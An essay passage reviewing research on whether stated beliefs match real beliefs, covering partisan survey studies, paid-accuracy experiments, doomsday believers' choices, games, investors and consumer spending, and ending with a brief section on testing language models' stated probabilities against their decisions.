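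Political scientists use the term "expressive responding" for survey answers that are more partisan than the respondent's underlying perceptions. A respondent who does this may be lying, or she may have jumped to a convenient conclusion when asked.

### Two photographs of a crowd

On the first full day of Donald Trump's presidency in 2017, his press secretary said that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Photographs showed a much smaller crowd than at Obama's inauguration in 2009. Over the next two days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults (*This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, 2017). They showed half the respondents a photograph of each crowd and asked which had more people. Trump's crowd was visibly smaller, but 15% of his voters picked it, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters. About 15% of Republicans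 and 4% of Democrats picked it.

The other half had to say which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters got this wrong. Many of them could have been guessing honestly, since they may never have seen the pictures before. The 15% who got the first question wrong are much harder to excuse, because they only had to look at the pictures. A few people will get any question wrong through carelessness, but that doesn't explain why Trump voters got this one wrong five times as often as nonvoters.

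*Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (Schaffner and Luks, 2018) reported the full study. Several years later, Robert Ross and Neil Levy repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, though it was weaker. So some people do say things in surveys that they don't believe. The experiment can't show how common this is, because the method works only for claims that nobody could believe, and there are few of those. Some Trump voters may also have answered correctly because they didn't recognise the photographs and saw no chance to show support for Trump.

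### Paying for correct answers

Payment works with a wider range of questions. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2015) begins with a simple model of why it might help. Suppose Helen, who opposes the mayor, thinks there is a 30% chance that crime rose last year and a 70% chance that it fell. In the model, she values an answer by how likely it is to be true, plus an extra benefit *c* if it hurts the mayor. Saying that crime rose is worth 0.3 + *c* to her and saying that it fell is worth 0.7, so she will say that it rose if *c* is more than 0.4.

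If a correct answer also earns her a prize worth 1, saying that crime rose is worth 0.6 + *c* and the other answer is worth 1.4, so she will say that crime rose only if *c* is more than 0.8. If cheering is worth 0.6 to her, the prize will change her answer. But if she has no idea whether crime rose, both answers are equally likely to win, and she may as well cheer however large the prize is. Members of two parties can therefore still give different answers when they are paid for correct ones, even if they have the same credences.

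In October 2008, Bullock and colleagues tested whether survey answers report what people believe. They asked 419 Democrats and Republicans about matters such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush, and scored each answer from 0 for the most Republican to 1 for the most Democratic. Among people who earned nothing for accuracy, the parties' average answers were 11.8% of the scale apart. The gap was 5.3% among people who received an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for each correct answer. Bullock and colleagues estimate that each entry was worth about 17 cents.

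In a second experiment, in 2012, payments of 10 cents to a dollar reduced the gap from 14.5% to 5.8%. When people could also earn a smaller amount by choosing "don't know", the gap fell to 2.8%, and nearly half of the answers were "don't know".

Some survey respondents earned a fifth as much for "don't know" as for a correct answer. They answered with a slider that covered a fifth of the scale, so a blind guess would have earned them the same on average, and anyone with even a vague idea of the answer could expect to earn more by guessing. Yet 46% of their answers were "don't know". Some may have preferred a small certain payment to a gamble, but a great many seem to have known that they didn't know the answer. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) reports that people chose "don't know" only 15% of the time when it earned them nothing.

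The fall in the partisan gap to 2.8% is weaker evidence of insincere answers than it seems. Bullock and colleagues gave everyone who said "don't know" the same score, whatever their party, so each such answer narrowed the gap automatically. The unpaid comparison group had no "don't know" option. As Malka and Adelman (2022) point out in *Expressive Survey Responding*, some people in the paid group may have given up a sincere best guess rather than a pretence.

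### Graham's reanalysis

The political scientist Matthew Graham reviewed this research in the *American Political Science Review*, applying the same analysis to the original data from 44 American studies in 25 articles, with about 71,000 respondents. The researchers in those studies had used four techniques besides payment and claims that nobody could believe.

The simplest way to encourage sincere answers is to ask people to answer honestly, or to have them promise to. This costs nothing and gives them no reason to look up the answer.

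Another way to reduce expressive responding is to first ask people the question they want to answer. A restaurant customer who can rate only the food may mark down an excellent meal to complain about a rude waiter. She will probably rate the food more fairly if she can rate the service first. Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, used this idea in four surveys in the United States and Israel, with 10,614 people. They asked whether statements such as "Barack Obama was born in the United States" were statements of fact or of opinion. Partisans tend to call a statement a fact if they agree with it. When people could first say whether they agreed with the statement or thought it was accurate, the parties' classifications moved closer together. Graham and Yair estimate that expressive responding had inflated the gap between the parties by 50–60% in the United States and about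 30% in Israel.

But people did not classify the statements more accurately overall. Some who had known the right classification and hidden it now gave it, while others who had been right only because the answer happened to suit them now got it wrong.

List experiments hide each person's answer. Researchers might give half of a sample four statements, and the other half the same four plus "Barack Obama is a Muslim", and ask everyone how many they believe, but not which. If the averages are 1.6 and 2.0, about 40% of the second group believe the extra statement. Using this method, Adam Berinsky estimated that 37% of Republicans believed it, while 44% agreed when he asked them directly. A list protects people from embarrassment, but someone who enjoys calling Obama a Muslim can still count that statement without believing it.

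Finally, researchers can check answers against records. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, a sizeable share of Florida Republicans who usually voted by post claimed that they usually voted in person. Graham counted only people who had used the same voting method in all four elections on record, since they were unlikely to have forgotten it.

| Technique | What Graham found |
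|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | The partisan gap shrank by about a third, across 23 treatments |
| Request or promise to be honest | It shrank by about 2% of the scale |
| Asking the question people want to answer | It also shrank by about 2% on average, but results varied a lot |
| List experiments | No evidence of expressive responding |
| Claims nobody could believe | Strong evidence, but only from the inauguration photographs |
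| Checks against records | Strong evidence, but only from the Florida voters |

Without any treatment, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed on average by about 19% of the scale. With treatment, they differed by about 14%, roughly a quarter less. Most of the gap remained, though some of the treatments may have been too weak to remove all the exaggeration.

Graham adds that partisanship is a modest part of what people believe. Across questions, the correlation between the average Democrat's answer and the average Republican's was 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it. These correlations show that members of both parties respond to the same facts, but they don't measure how far apart the parties' answers are. If Republicans' answers were always exactly 30 points higher than Democrats', the correlation would be 1.

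It is also unclear why payment did better than a request. Payment may be a stronger motive, but it may also lead people to look up the answer or to give the one they think the researchers want. In three experiments that randomly assigned people to one or the other, payment worked much better than a request in one and no better in the other two. The evidence of expressive responding also varied by topic. It was strong for the economy, guns and immigration, and weak for COVID-19. These differences may only reflect how researchers studied each topic, because 29 of the 44 studies covered a single topic and only four used more than one kind of technique.

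### Misreporting or biased inference

Suppose Helen says crime rose, but changes her answer when the researchers offer her money. On one account, she knew crime had fallen and said otherwise to hurt the mayor. This is deliberate misreporting, and it resembles the cheering that Yudkowsky saw in the pagan on the panel.

On the other account, Helen had never thought about the crime figures. When asked, she first thought that the mayor was doing a bad job, and concluded that crime had probably risen. Political scientists call this congenial inference. The prospect of money made her think for longer, and she remembered a neighbour saying that the streets had been quieter. On the judgement view, she believed her first answer when she gave it, however poor her reasons were.

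Bullock and Lenz describe a third possibility, that Helen's party-friendly answer is her best guess. She may sincerely think that the mayor's party manages the police badly and have nothing else to go on. This explanation involves no bias towards a pleasing answer.

Most payment studies can't separate these accounts, since money could make people more honest or more careful. The photograph study can, because nobody needs to search her memory to see which crowd is bigger. Researchers can also mention the payment only after people have read the question. People can then reach a biased conclusion before they have any reason to be careful, so if payment still changes their answers, they were probably misreporting. This works only once per person, because after the first question everyone expects to be paid. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar instead let people choose which sources to consult before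 answering. Payment did not change the sources they chose, which is evidence against one form of biased inference and makes misreporting a more likely explanation.

Both accounts predict that strong partisans will respond more expressively than weak ones, since they presumably enjoy cheering more and their loyalties should distort their reasoning more. But Graham found that the treatments reduced the gap by about a fifth among both strong partisans and people who only lean towards a party, and by about a quarter among weak partisans. Education should matter too, since a person has to know which answer favours her side, but the treatments changed graduates' answers no more than those of people who had left education after high school.

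The result for strong partisans may be less damaging than it seems, because the treatments reveal only the exaggeration they remove. If strong partisans exaggerate more but also care more about doing it (a high *c* in the model), a few cents may change their answers no more than anyone else's. The same explanation works for education only if graduates also happen to care more about cheering.

### Forecasts of inflation

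*When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) reports a much larger effect. About 1,000 Americans forecast inflation over the next year in September 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and about 1,000 did so in March 2025, when Donald Trump was. Some would receive a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 if their forecast was accurate. Nobody could look up the answer, because the year they were forecasting hadn't happened yet.

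| Forecast of inflation | Democrats, no reward for accuracy | Democrats, rewarded | Republicans, no reward for accuracy | Republicans, rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, mean | 2.1% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| September 2024, median | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| March 2025, mean | 14.9% | 6.3% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| March 2025, median | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Rholes and Wabitsch calculated how far, on average, one party's forecasts would have to move to match the other's. Rewards for accuracy reduced this distance from 8.6 to 2.2 percentage points in the first survey and from 18.2 to 6.1 in the second, or by about 70% overall. They conclude that most of the disagreement came from people reporting beliefs they didn't hold.

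This figure is so much higher than Graham's partly because people could type in any number. A Democrat who forecast inflation of 60% moved her party's average a long way, whereas on most of Graham's scales nobody could go beyond the last option. The parties' medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect, were much closer together even without rewards. In March 2025 they were 3.2 points apart without rewards and 2.0 with them, a fall of a little over a third. Graham's average also includes requests and other weak treatments, and he too found strong evidence of expressive responding about the economy.

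The rewards may also have made people answer more carefully. Those who could earn money for their first forecast were 13 percentage points less likely to give a round number. In September 2024, rewards also lowered the average forecast among independents, who have no party to favor, from 8.4% to 3.4%.

Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, though. Rewards had the largest effect on Republicans under Biden and on Democrats under Trump, so something about being out of power made people's forecasts more extreme. They may have wanted to criticise the president, or they may have felt gloomy and typed the first large number that came to mind. Rholes and Wabitsch's conclusion fits the first explanation better.

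### Guessing in knowledge surveys

Polls can also widen partisan gaps by encouraging people to guess. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, cite an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered a "don't know" option. In a 2017 experiment, they asked nine questions on topics such as Obama's birthplace and global warming. With the usual wording, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. When the researchers offered "don't know" and told people that it was fine not to know, the gap fell to 21 points.

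Almost all of this change came from questions where the truth suited the respondent's party. Fewer people answered those correctly, while about as many as before answered the others correctly. This is good evidence of partisan guessing, because discouraging random guesses should have reduced correct answers to both kinds of question. Some Democrats, for instance, may have answered that Obama was born in the United States because they were loyal to him, without knowing whether it was true. Like Graham and Yair's surveys, this experiment suggests that ordinary polls exaggerate how much people know and how much they disagree.

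In another version, people rated each claim from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and Shen and colleagues counted only completely confident answers as knowledge. The gap halved again, from 22 points to about 10. But a stricter standard can shrink a gap for reasons unrelated to partisanship. If 60% of one group and 38% of another answer correctly, and half of those correct in each group are completely sure, counting only the sure ones cuts the gap from 22 points to 11. In a second survey, confidence scoring did not significantly change the gap across all four questions combined.

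Shen and colleagues conclude that guessing by people who don't know the answer inflates partisan gaps more than cheering by people who do. Their claim about guessing is convincing, but their experiment couldn't show that cheering is rare, since someone who knows the truth and wants to cheer can ignore the "don't know" option and pick the false answer.

The wording of a question can also remind people which party a fact reflects well or badly on. In a 2012 survey, Shen and colleagues asked whether unemployment had fallen since the 2010 elections. When the question mentioned that Republicans had regained control of Congress, Democrats were about 4 points more likely than Republicans to say correctly that unemployment had fallen. When it instead mentioned that Democrats had kept the Senate, the gap was about 20 points. The wording can't have changed what people knew about unemployment.

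### Claims that people seem to mean

The early studies that paid people for correct answers mostly asked about subjects few people dispute, such as how much the government spends on servicing its debt. When Peterson and Iyengar asked about illegal voting, climate change and other disputed subjects, most of the partisan gaps were between 30 and 50 percentage points, and payment reduced them by about a third. In a later study of beliefs about COVID-19, paying 25 cents or a dollar per correct answer did not reduce the gaps.

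In an April 2020 survey, Hunt Allcott and his colleagues asked people to predict how many COVID-19 cases there would be that month. Democrats predicted more than Republicans, and paying people for accurate predictions didn't narrow the gap. But payment greatly reduced the gap in predictions of Trump's approval rating for handling the pandemic. Perhaps people used the approval question to give their own opinion of Trump, but said what they expected about the number of cases.

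Incentives can also have little effect on whether people endorse rumours. Berinsky offered to let some people finish his survey five minutes early if they said that Obama was not a Muslim. Among Republicans, 42% of those who got this offer still said that he was, compared with 44% of those who did not.

People also seem to mean it when they say that Trump really won the 2020 election. Graham and Yair (2023) found that people who were confident about this claim stayed confident over time, which is unusual for false political beliefs. Supporters of Trump's earlier claim that millions of people had voted illegally in 2016 were less steady. Some of those who endorsed the 2020 claim, however, only suspected that it was probably true. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025) also tested whether people were sincere about election falsehoods, using eight rounds of interviews during and after the 2020 campaign,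 in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election*. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, a summary of their findings by Nisbet's research centre, CCPP, concludes that people do believe them.

### Whether this is good news for democracy

If voters know more than they admit, they may still be able to reward good governments and punish bad ones. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna, who ran some of the first payment experiments, therefore called their results "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy". Malka and Adelman disagree because they think the loyalty that makes people cheer for their party in a survey also decides how they vote, so knowing the facts won't change much.

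They argue that partisans treat factual claims as interchangeable ways to justify a side they have already chosen. In a study by Martin Bisgaard, partisans often accepted bad economic news under a president of their own party but said he wasn't responsible. When Khanna and Sood paid people to read a table of evidence correctly, those who admitted it went against their views tended to dismiss the study it came from. Helen might likewise concede that crime fell but credit the previous mayor.

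Surveys that pay for correct answers may also be unlike real political life. Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews paid everyone in their experiment for correct answers, but in some groups the payment depended on a majority vote. The partisan gap was about 5 points when payment depended on each person's own answers and about 13 when it depended on the vote. A single vote rarely changes the result, so people lose little by voting for the answer that favors their party, and they lose even less in a national election.

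Bullock and colleagues' first experiment can support either side. Among unpaid people, those whose answers were one standard deviation more favourable to Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely to plan to vote for Obama, compared with 13 points among paid people. Bullock and colleagues infer that ordinary surveys exaggerate how closely factual beliefs are linked to votes. Malka and Adelman infer that unpaid answers are a better guide to the loyalties behind people's votes. Both can be right, since an answer may reveal a good deal about someone's loyalty but little about what she believes.

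In discussing the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Malka and Adelman see little reason to expect that Trump supporters who insincerely said the election was stolen would behave differently from those who meant it. Graham replies that people who don't believe a claim shouldn't count as believers just because they act as we assume a believer would. This seems right, at least when the action is voting or attending a rally, because a loyal supporter might do either even if she didn't think the election was stolen.

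Graham thinks the answer depends partly on why people respond expressively. If Helen knows that crime fell and only pretends otherwise, she can use that knowledge when she votes, though Malka and Adelman doubt that she will. If her dislike of the mayor led her to conclude that crime rose, she will probably conclude the same when she votes, because nobody will be paying her to reconsider. Her unpaid answer would then be a better guide than her paid one to the judgement she votes on.

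## Whether people act on the beliefs they state

Paying people for accuracy shows whether they will change an answer for money, but not whether they use the belief for anything else. To learn that, researchers have to compare what people say with the choices those people make.

### Five dollars before the end of the world

Harold Camping, who ran a network of Christian radio stations called Family Radio, predicted that the world would begin to end on 21 May 2011. The saved would rise to heaven that day, and everyone else would suffer five months of disasters before God destroyed the Earth. Neither group would have any use for money. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used this prediction in *The Economics of Faith* to test whether Camping's followers meant what they said.

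In the two weeks before the predicted end, the researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California. They asked his followers to choose between $5 immediately and larger sums four weeks later, after the date had passed. For comparison, they offered the same choices to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but they think nobody can know the date.

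The researchers used a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Each person saw a picture of 50 balls marked with sums from $1 to $500, and circled every sum she would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. Coin flips then decided whether her choices would count. If they did, a researcher drew a ball. She got a postdated cheque for the sum on it if she had circled that sum, and $5 straight away if she hadn't.

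The median among the 29 Adventists was willing to wait for $7. Of the 23 followers, 22 would not wait for less than $500, and the other wanted at least $200.

To turn these answers into credences, suppose that a person is indifferent between $5 now and *v* dollars in four weeks. Let *p* be her credence that the world will carry on as usual, and let *d* be the value to her now of a dollar she is sure to get in four weeks. Then

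5 = *d* × *p* × *v*.

The Adventists mostly didn't believe in the date, so we can set *p* to 1 for them, which gives *d* = 5/7, or about 0.71. If the followers were equally patient, the median follower's *p* was 5 ÷ (5/7 × 500) = 7/500, or 0.014. Her credence that the world was about to end was therefore at least 98.6%, since $500 was the most anyone could ask for. Even the follower who wanted $200 had a credence of 96.5%. Nearly all the followers had said in the questionnaire that they were certain.

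This calculation assumes that followers and Adventists trusted the researchers equally to pay, but the result depends little on that assumption. If followers thought a later payment was only a tenth as likely to arrive as the Adventists did, *p* would be 0.14, and the median follower's credence in the end of the world would still be at least 86%.

The small stakes are a bigger problem. Someone who was sure that the world would go on, and circled every sum above $5, could expect about $79 if her choices counted. Insisting on $5 would cost her about $74. Her choices had a one in two chance of counting in one version of the experiment and a one in sixteen chance in the other, so the expected cost was about $37 in the first and less than $5 in the second. A follower with private doubts might have paid that much to feel faithful, just as Helen might give up nine cents to say something damaging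 about the mayor. The followers chose the same way in both versions, which suggests that cost didn't matter to them, but 23 people are too few to show this reliably. The researchers' ethics board didn't allow larger sums.

The followers were also probably more committed than most of Camping's radio audience, since they went to his Bible study in the days before the predicted end. But about half of those who read the consent form declined to take part. Some people refused because the study seemed like gambling or like working on the Sabbath, and they may have been the strictest believers.

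Still, the results are hard to explain if the followers were only professing a belief. They chose privately, and if they had secretly expected an ordinary June, they should have chosen much as the Adventists did. Van Leeuwen could reply that the researchers approached them outside a Bible study, where he would expect a religious credence to guide what people do. Making the same offer at their workplaces would have been a better test. Several followers told the researchers that they were making other financial decisions with the date in mind, which suggests that the belief also affected them elsewhere.

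When the day passed uneventfully, followers on an online message board kept revising the prediction. Two hours after the predicted start of the end, the board's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the moderator had overlooked daylight saving time. The revisions continued until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgement had taken place. So the belief guided choices as a factual belief does in Van Leeuwen's scheme, but it survived contrary evidence as a religious credence does.

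### Best responses in games

Camping's followers were certain, but people who are unsure act much less consistently on the beliefs they state, even when those beliefs have nothing to do with faith or politics.

Economists use simple games to study whether people act on the beliefs they state. Suppose Nora chooses Top or Bottom while Luke, in another room, chooses Left or Right. Top pays Nora $8 if Luke chooses Left and $2 if he chooses Right. Bottom pays her $3 if he chooses Left and $5 if he chooses Right. If she says there is an 80% chance that he will choose Right, her expected payoff is $3.20 from Top and $4.60 from Bottom. Bottom is then her best response, the choice with the highest expected payoff given her stated beliefs.

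Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games with three options for each player and estimate how likely their opponent was to choose each option. On average, players' choices did not fit their stated beliefs in nearly half of the games.

The players seemed to think about their opponents more carefully when they stated beliefs than when they chose. Roughly speaking, they chose as if the opponent would pick at random, but they stated beliefs that assumed he would think somewhat strategically. If Nora followed this pattern, she would choose Top, because it pays her $5 on average against a random opponent and Bottom pays $4. When the researchers asked her to predict Luke's choice, she would consider his payoffs, notice that Right was usually better for him, and give it an 80% chance. Bottom would be the better choice given that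 forecast, but she would still have chosen Top.

Other experiments have found the same kind of inconsistency. Wolff and Folli's *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* lists results from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker and from six other studies, by Nyarko and Schotter (2002), Rey-Biel (2009), Ivanov (2011), Danz, Fehr and Kübler (2012), Hyndman and colleagues (2012), and Manski and Neri (2013). The last column below gives the rate expected if people chose at random.

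| Study | Options per player | Best-response rate | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% (59% if players stated beliefs first) | 33% |
| Danz, Fehr and Kübler | 3 | 63% | 33% |
| Hyndman and colleagues | 3 | 66% | 33% |
| Hyndman and colleagues | 4 | 56% | 25% |
| Ivanov | 3 | 68% | 33% |
| Ivanov | 2 | 57% | 50% |
| Rey-Biel, one player's gain is the other's loss | 3 | 69% | 33% |
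| Rey-Biel, other games | 3 | 65% | 33% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 50% |

Economists usually assume that people make careless errors 5–10% of the time. That could explain Manski and Neri's result, but not the others.

### A fresh belief each time

Wolff and Folli suspected that people are inconsistent because they are unsure what they believe. In their example, a colleague offers someone a bet on her favourite football team. During the conversation, she puts her team's chances at 60% and accepts. On the way home she thinks about an injured striker and lowers her estimate to 33%, though she has learned nothing new. She will probably change her mind again tomorrow. If the bet had been on a coin toss, she would have said 50% every time.

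In the belief-sampling model, a person has a range of possible credences in a proposition rather than a single one, and some are more likely to come to mind than others. Whenever she needs the belief, she draws a value from this range and treats it as if it were her settled opinion. If she has to report the belief and also make a choice, she draws a separate value for each.

Suppose the fan starts with no idea how good her team is, then sees it win two matches against this opponent and lose one. A Beta(3,2) distribution, with an average of 0.6, would describe her range of estimates for the team's chance of winning. The probability that a value sampled from it falls below *x* is 4*x*³ − 3*x*⁴, so the probability that it falls below one half is 4/8 − 3/16 = 5/16.

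Now someone asks the fan how likely her team is to win, and someone else offers her an even-money bet on whichever team she likes. In standard theory she would say 60% and back her own team. In the model, her report favours her team with probability 11/16, and so does her bet, but each depends on a separate draw. They agree if both draws are above one half or both are below it, and the probability of this is

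(11/16)² + (5/16)² = 146/256 ≈ 0.57.

She would therefore contradict herself about 43% of the time, although she is sincere in what she says and wants to win the bet.

More evidence usually makes her more consistent. If she had seen 30 matches and her team had won 20, only about 3.5% of her draws would fall below one half, and her report and her bet would agree about 93% of the time. But evidence that conflicts with what she already thinks can make her less consistent. If her team lost a fourth match after winning two of the first three, her draws would be equally likely to fall on either side of one half, so her report and her bet would agree only half the time.

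### Testing the model

Wolff and Folli developed the model to explain the result of an experiment in which 55 people played 24 rounds of a game. Players chose one of four boxes and won €7 if they avoided the box that a participant in an earlier experiment had chosen. Their best choice was the box they thought that person was least likely to have chosen. Before choosing, they saw how up to 360 earlier participants had chosen. Wolff and Folli expected people who saw more of these choices to act more consistently with their stated beliefs, but they didn't. When a stated belief singled out one best box, people chose that box 68% of the time, however much information they had.

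The model suggests that information helped some people and unsettled others. Wolff and Folli couldn't observe what people had thought beforehand, so they checked whether the box each person called least likely was also the least popular in the sample she had seen. When the two matched, the best-response rate rose from about 74% with very little information to 81% with the most, according to a line fitted to the data. When they didn't, the rate fell from about 62% to 47%.

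This fits the model, but careless reporting could produce a similar pattern. Suppose someone sees 300 earlier choices, sensibly picks the least popular box, and then makes a mistake when entering her belief. Her reported belief will match neither the sample nor her choice. Since Wolff and Folli used the reports to sort people into groups, people who made such mistakes would end up in the less consistent group.

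Their second experiment tested the model more directly. Fifty-eight new participants stated a belief, waited seven seconds, and answered the same question again without any new information. In at least two of the six rounds, 43 of them named a different box as least likely the second time, and only five never did. People whose choice had fitted their first report were about 20 percentage points more likely to name the same box again than people whose choice had not. The researchers had said they were interested in whether estimates change over time, which may have encouraged people to change theirs. But that wouldn't explain why people who had already been inconsistent changed more.

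In a third experiment, people also rated how certain they were. As the model predicts, they were more likely to best respond in rounds where they felt more certain than usual, but the effect was small. Wolff and Folli excluded 30 of the 110 participants because in at least half of the rounds those 30 had picked the box they called most likely to lose. Some of those people probably misunderstood the game, and milder confusion may explain some of the inconsistency among the rest.

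People also make more mistakes when they have little to lose. If the fan thinks her team has a 51% chance of winning, she loses almost nothing by backing the other side. Wolff and Folli found this effect too, but after they accounted for it, uncertainty still helped to predict who would be inconsistent.

The players could have been sincere despite these mismatches. They earned money both for accurate reports and for good choices, and they had no party or church to support. Some may have moved their reports towards the middle out of caution, as the Pittsburgh students did, but doing this evenly to four probabilities doesn't change which one is lowest. So a single mismatch between a person's words and her bet doesn't show that she didn't mean what she said, because she may have thought about the question separately each time.

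Repeated measurements can help separate uncertainty from insincerity. An uncertain person's answers should vary in both directions, while someone who exaggerates for her party should err in its favor. Belief sampling also can't explain why paying for accuracy narrows the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. In a large group, high and low draws would cancel out, so each party's average answer would be about the same with or without payment.

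### Investors and their portfolios

Investors have much more at stake than players of laboratory games, which are unfamiliar and involve only a few euros. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) matched 46,419 survey responses from clients of the asset manager Vanguard to their holdings. The average respondent was about 60 years old and had $520,000 invested with the firm.

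Clients who expected higher returns from the stock market did hold more of their money in shares, but the difference was small. For each extra percentage point of return that they expected over the next year, they held about 0.7 percentage points more in shares. Giglio and colleagues compare this with a standard model by the economist Robert Merton, in which the share of wealth that a person should put into stocks is

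(expected return − safe return) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of returns).

Stock returns have historically had a standard deviation of about 20% a year, or a variance of 0.04. For an investor with a typical risk aversion of 4, each extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share of the portfolio held in stocks by 1 ÷ (4 × 0.04), or 6.25 percentage points. In the model, an investor who expects a return of 10% should therefore hold about 31 points more in stocks than one who expects 5%. In the data, the difference was about 3.5 points.

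Part of the difference comes from noise in the answers. The survey asked about expected returns in two ways, first for a single figure and then for the chances of various outcomes, and the correlation between the two was only 0.49. When Giglio and colleagues combined the answers to reduce the noise, the estimated effect rose from 0.7 to about 1.2 points. These results are consistent with people forming a new belief for each question, though they may also have found one of the questions confusing.

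Ordinary obstacles explain some of the rest. Selling shares can mean paying tax, and the same people's holdings followed their beliefs slightly more closely in tax-advantaged accounts. Many people also seldom look at their investments. The effect was about 1.8 points among clients who traded a lot and 0.7 among those who hardly traded. It was also stronger among people who said they were extremely confident in their forecasts. For clients who traded often, logged in often and were extremely confident, the estimate was about 3.6 points, but this group was so small that the true figure could be much lower or higher.

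A change in an investor's beliefs barely predicted when she would trade, but once she did trade, her beliefs helped to predict whether she bought or sold shares, and how much. On the action view, many of these investors seem to have had dispositions they had not yet had occasion to act on. Someone who looked only at their portfolios would have underestimated how much they disagreed about the market.

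Only about 3% of clients answered this survey when Vanguard first contacted them, and respondents were wealthier and traded more than other clients. Since frequent traders' portfolios follow their beliefs more closely, the link between beliefs and portfolios may be even weaker among investors in general.

### Partisans and their spending

Partisans' expectations change much faster than investors' portfolios. Between October and December 2024, as Donald Trump won back the presidency, the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment fell from 91.4 to 70.9 among Democrats and rose from 53.6 to 81.6 among Republicans, according to Axios' *Democrats are gloomy about the economy, and Republicans are optimistic* (2024). People who really expect hard times would likely save more and put off buying a car.

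Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2018), in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, found that expectations shifted sharply along party lines after the elections of 2008 and 2016, but actual household spending did not. The study compared counties using records such as new-car registrations and credit-card spending. According to a summary of the research by Chicago Booth, the business school where Sufi teaches, Republicans told the polling firm Gallup after the 2016 election that their spending had gone up by 6%. Yet by June 2017, car buying had not risen in the counties that voted most heavily for Trump. So people may have been showing support for their party when they described their own behaviour, as well as when they described the economy.

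But counties are large and politically mixed, and people don't buy cars very often. In *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, Kamdar and Ray (2024) compared about 17,000 zip codes, using data from about 60,000 households that scan what they buy, mostly groceries and household goods. In the weeks after the 2016 election, spending rose by about 0.05% more for each extra percentage point in Trump's margin. On this estimate, spending in a zip code that Trump won by 50 points would rise by 5% relative to spending in one he lost by 50.

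That would be a large effect for groceries, but the estimate depends on which years are compared. When Kamdar and Ray averaged over the weeks after the election, the same two zip codes differed by 4% using data from 2014 to 2016, by 1.8% using 2015 and 2016, and by 1.3% using 2016 alone. All three estimates were positive, so spending probably did respond, but the response seems to have been small compared with the change in what people said. After Joe Biden won in 2020, Republican households cut their spending relative to Democratic ones. That evidence is weaker because the pandemic had already changed the two groups' spending differently.

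Partisans may also act on their expectations in bigger decisions. *The Political Economy of Home Buying* reports that voters are more likely to buy a home when their own party is in power.

Spending may change so little because people don't believe their own forecasts. Rholes and Wabitsch's inflation experiment supports this, since forecasts became much less extreme when people were paid for accuracy. The forecasts could also be sincere but have little to do with a household's budget. A nurse might honestly expect a recession under a president she dislikes but also expect to keep her job, and so have no reason to spend less.

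Wang, Koh and Monninger (2026), in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, defend the second explanation. Using surveys from 12 presidential election cycles since 1980, they find that people's expectations for the national economy reverse along party lines when the presidency changes parties, while their expectations for their own finances and jobs hardly change. If they are right, people like the nurse spend consistently with their beliefs about their own finances, and researchers were wrong to compare that spending with their beliefs about the national economy. Levy makes a similar point about religious beliefs that people have few chances to act on.

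The surveys mostly didn't record which party people supported, so Wang and colleagues guessed it from details such as age, education and region. Where they could check, they were right only 56.7% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Their model allows for such errors, which should make partisan shifts harder to detect in both kinds of expectation, so the errors don't easily explain why only one kind shifts. But they could hide a modest partisan shift in what people expect for themselves. Kamdar and Ray, who used respondents' own reports of their party, found that expectations about personal finances and the national economy rose and fell together. If they are right, the nurse would probably become gloomier about her own prospects too, and her unchanged spending would again need explaining.

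## Statements and beliefs in language models

Researchers can ask a language model what it believes and then test its choices in a separate conversation, where its earlier answer can't influence it. For example, they can describe a patient and ask how likely he is to be ill, then open a new conversation, describe him again and ask whether to treat him. A person asked both questions would remember her first answer and might choose to match it. Researchers can also repeat each question many times to find out how often the model makes each choice. But they can't pay a model for accuracy as they would pay a person, and they don't know what it wants, if it wants anything.

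Whether language models believe anything is in dispute. A sceptic can say that a model's "30%" is just text, with no connection to whatever the model produces next. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes the interpretationist answer of Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. This is close to the view that belief is what guides action, and it means that experiments can help to answer whether models have beliefs. Someone who thinks that belief requires conscious judgement could accept all the experimental results and still deny that models have beliefs.

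### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) proposes a test of whether a model's stated probability, such as the probability that a patient is ill, is the belief behind its decisions. If it is, then once we know the probability, knowing the decision should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. The decision should also shift as the probability rises.

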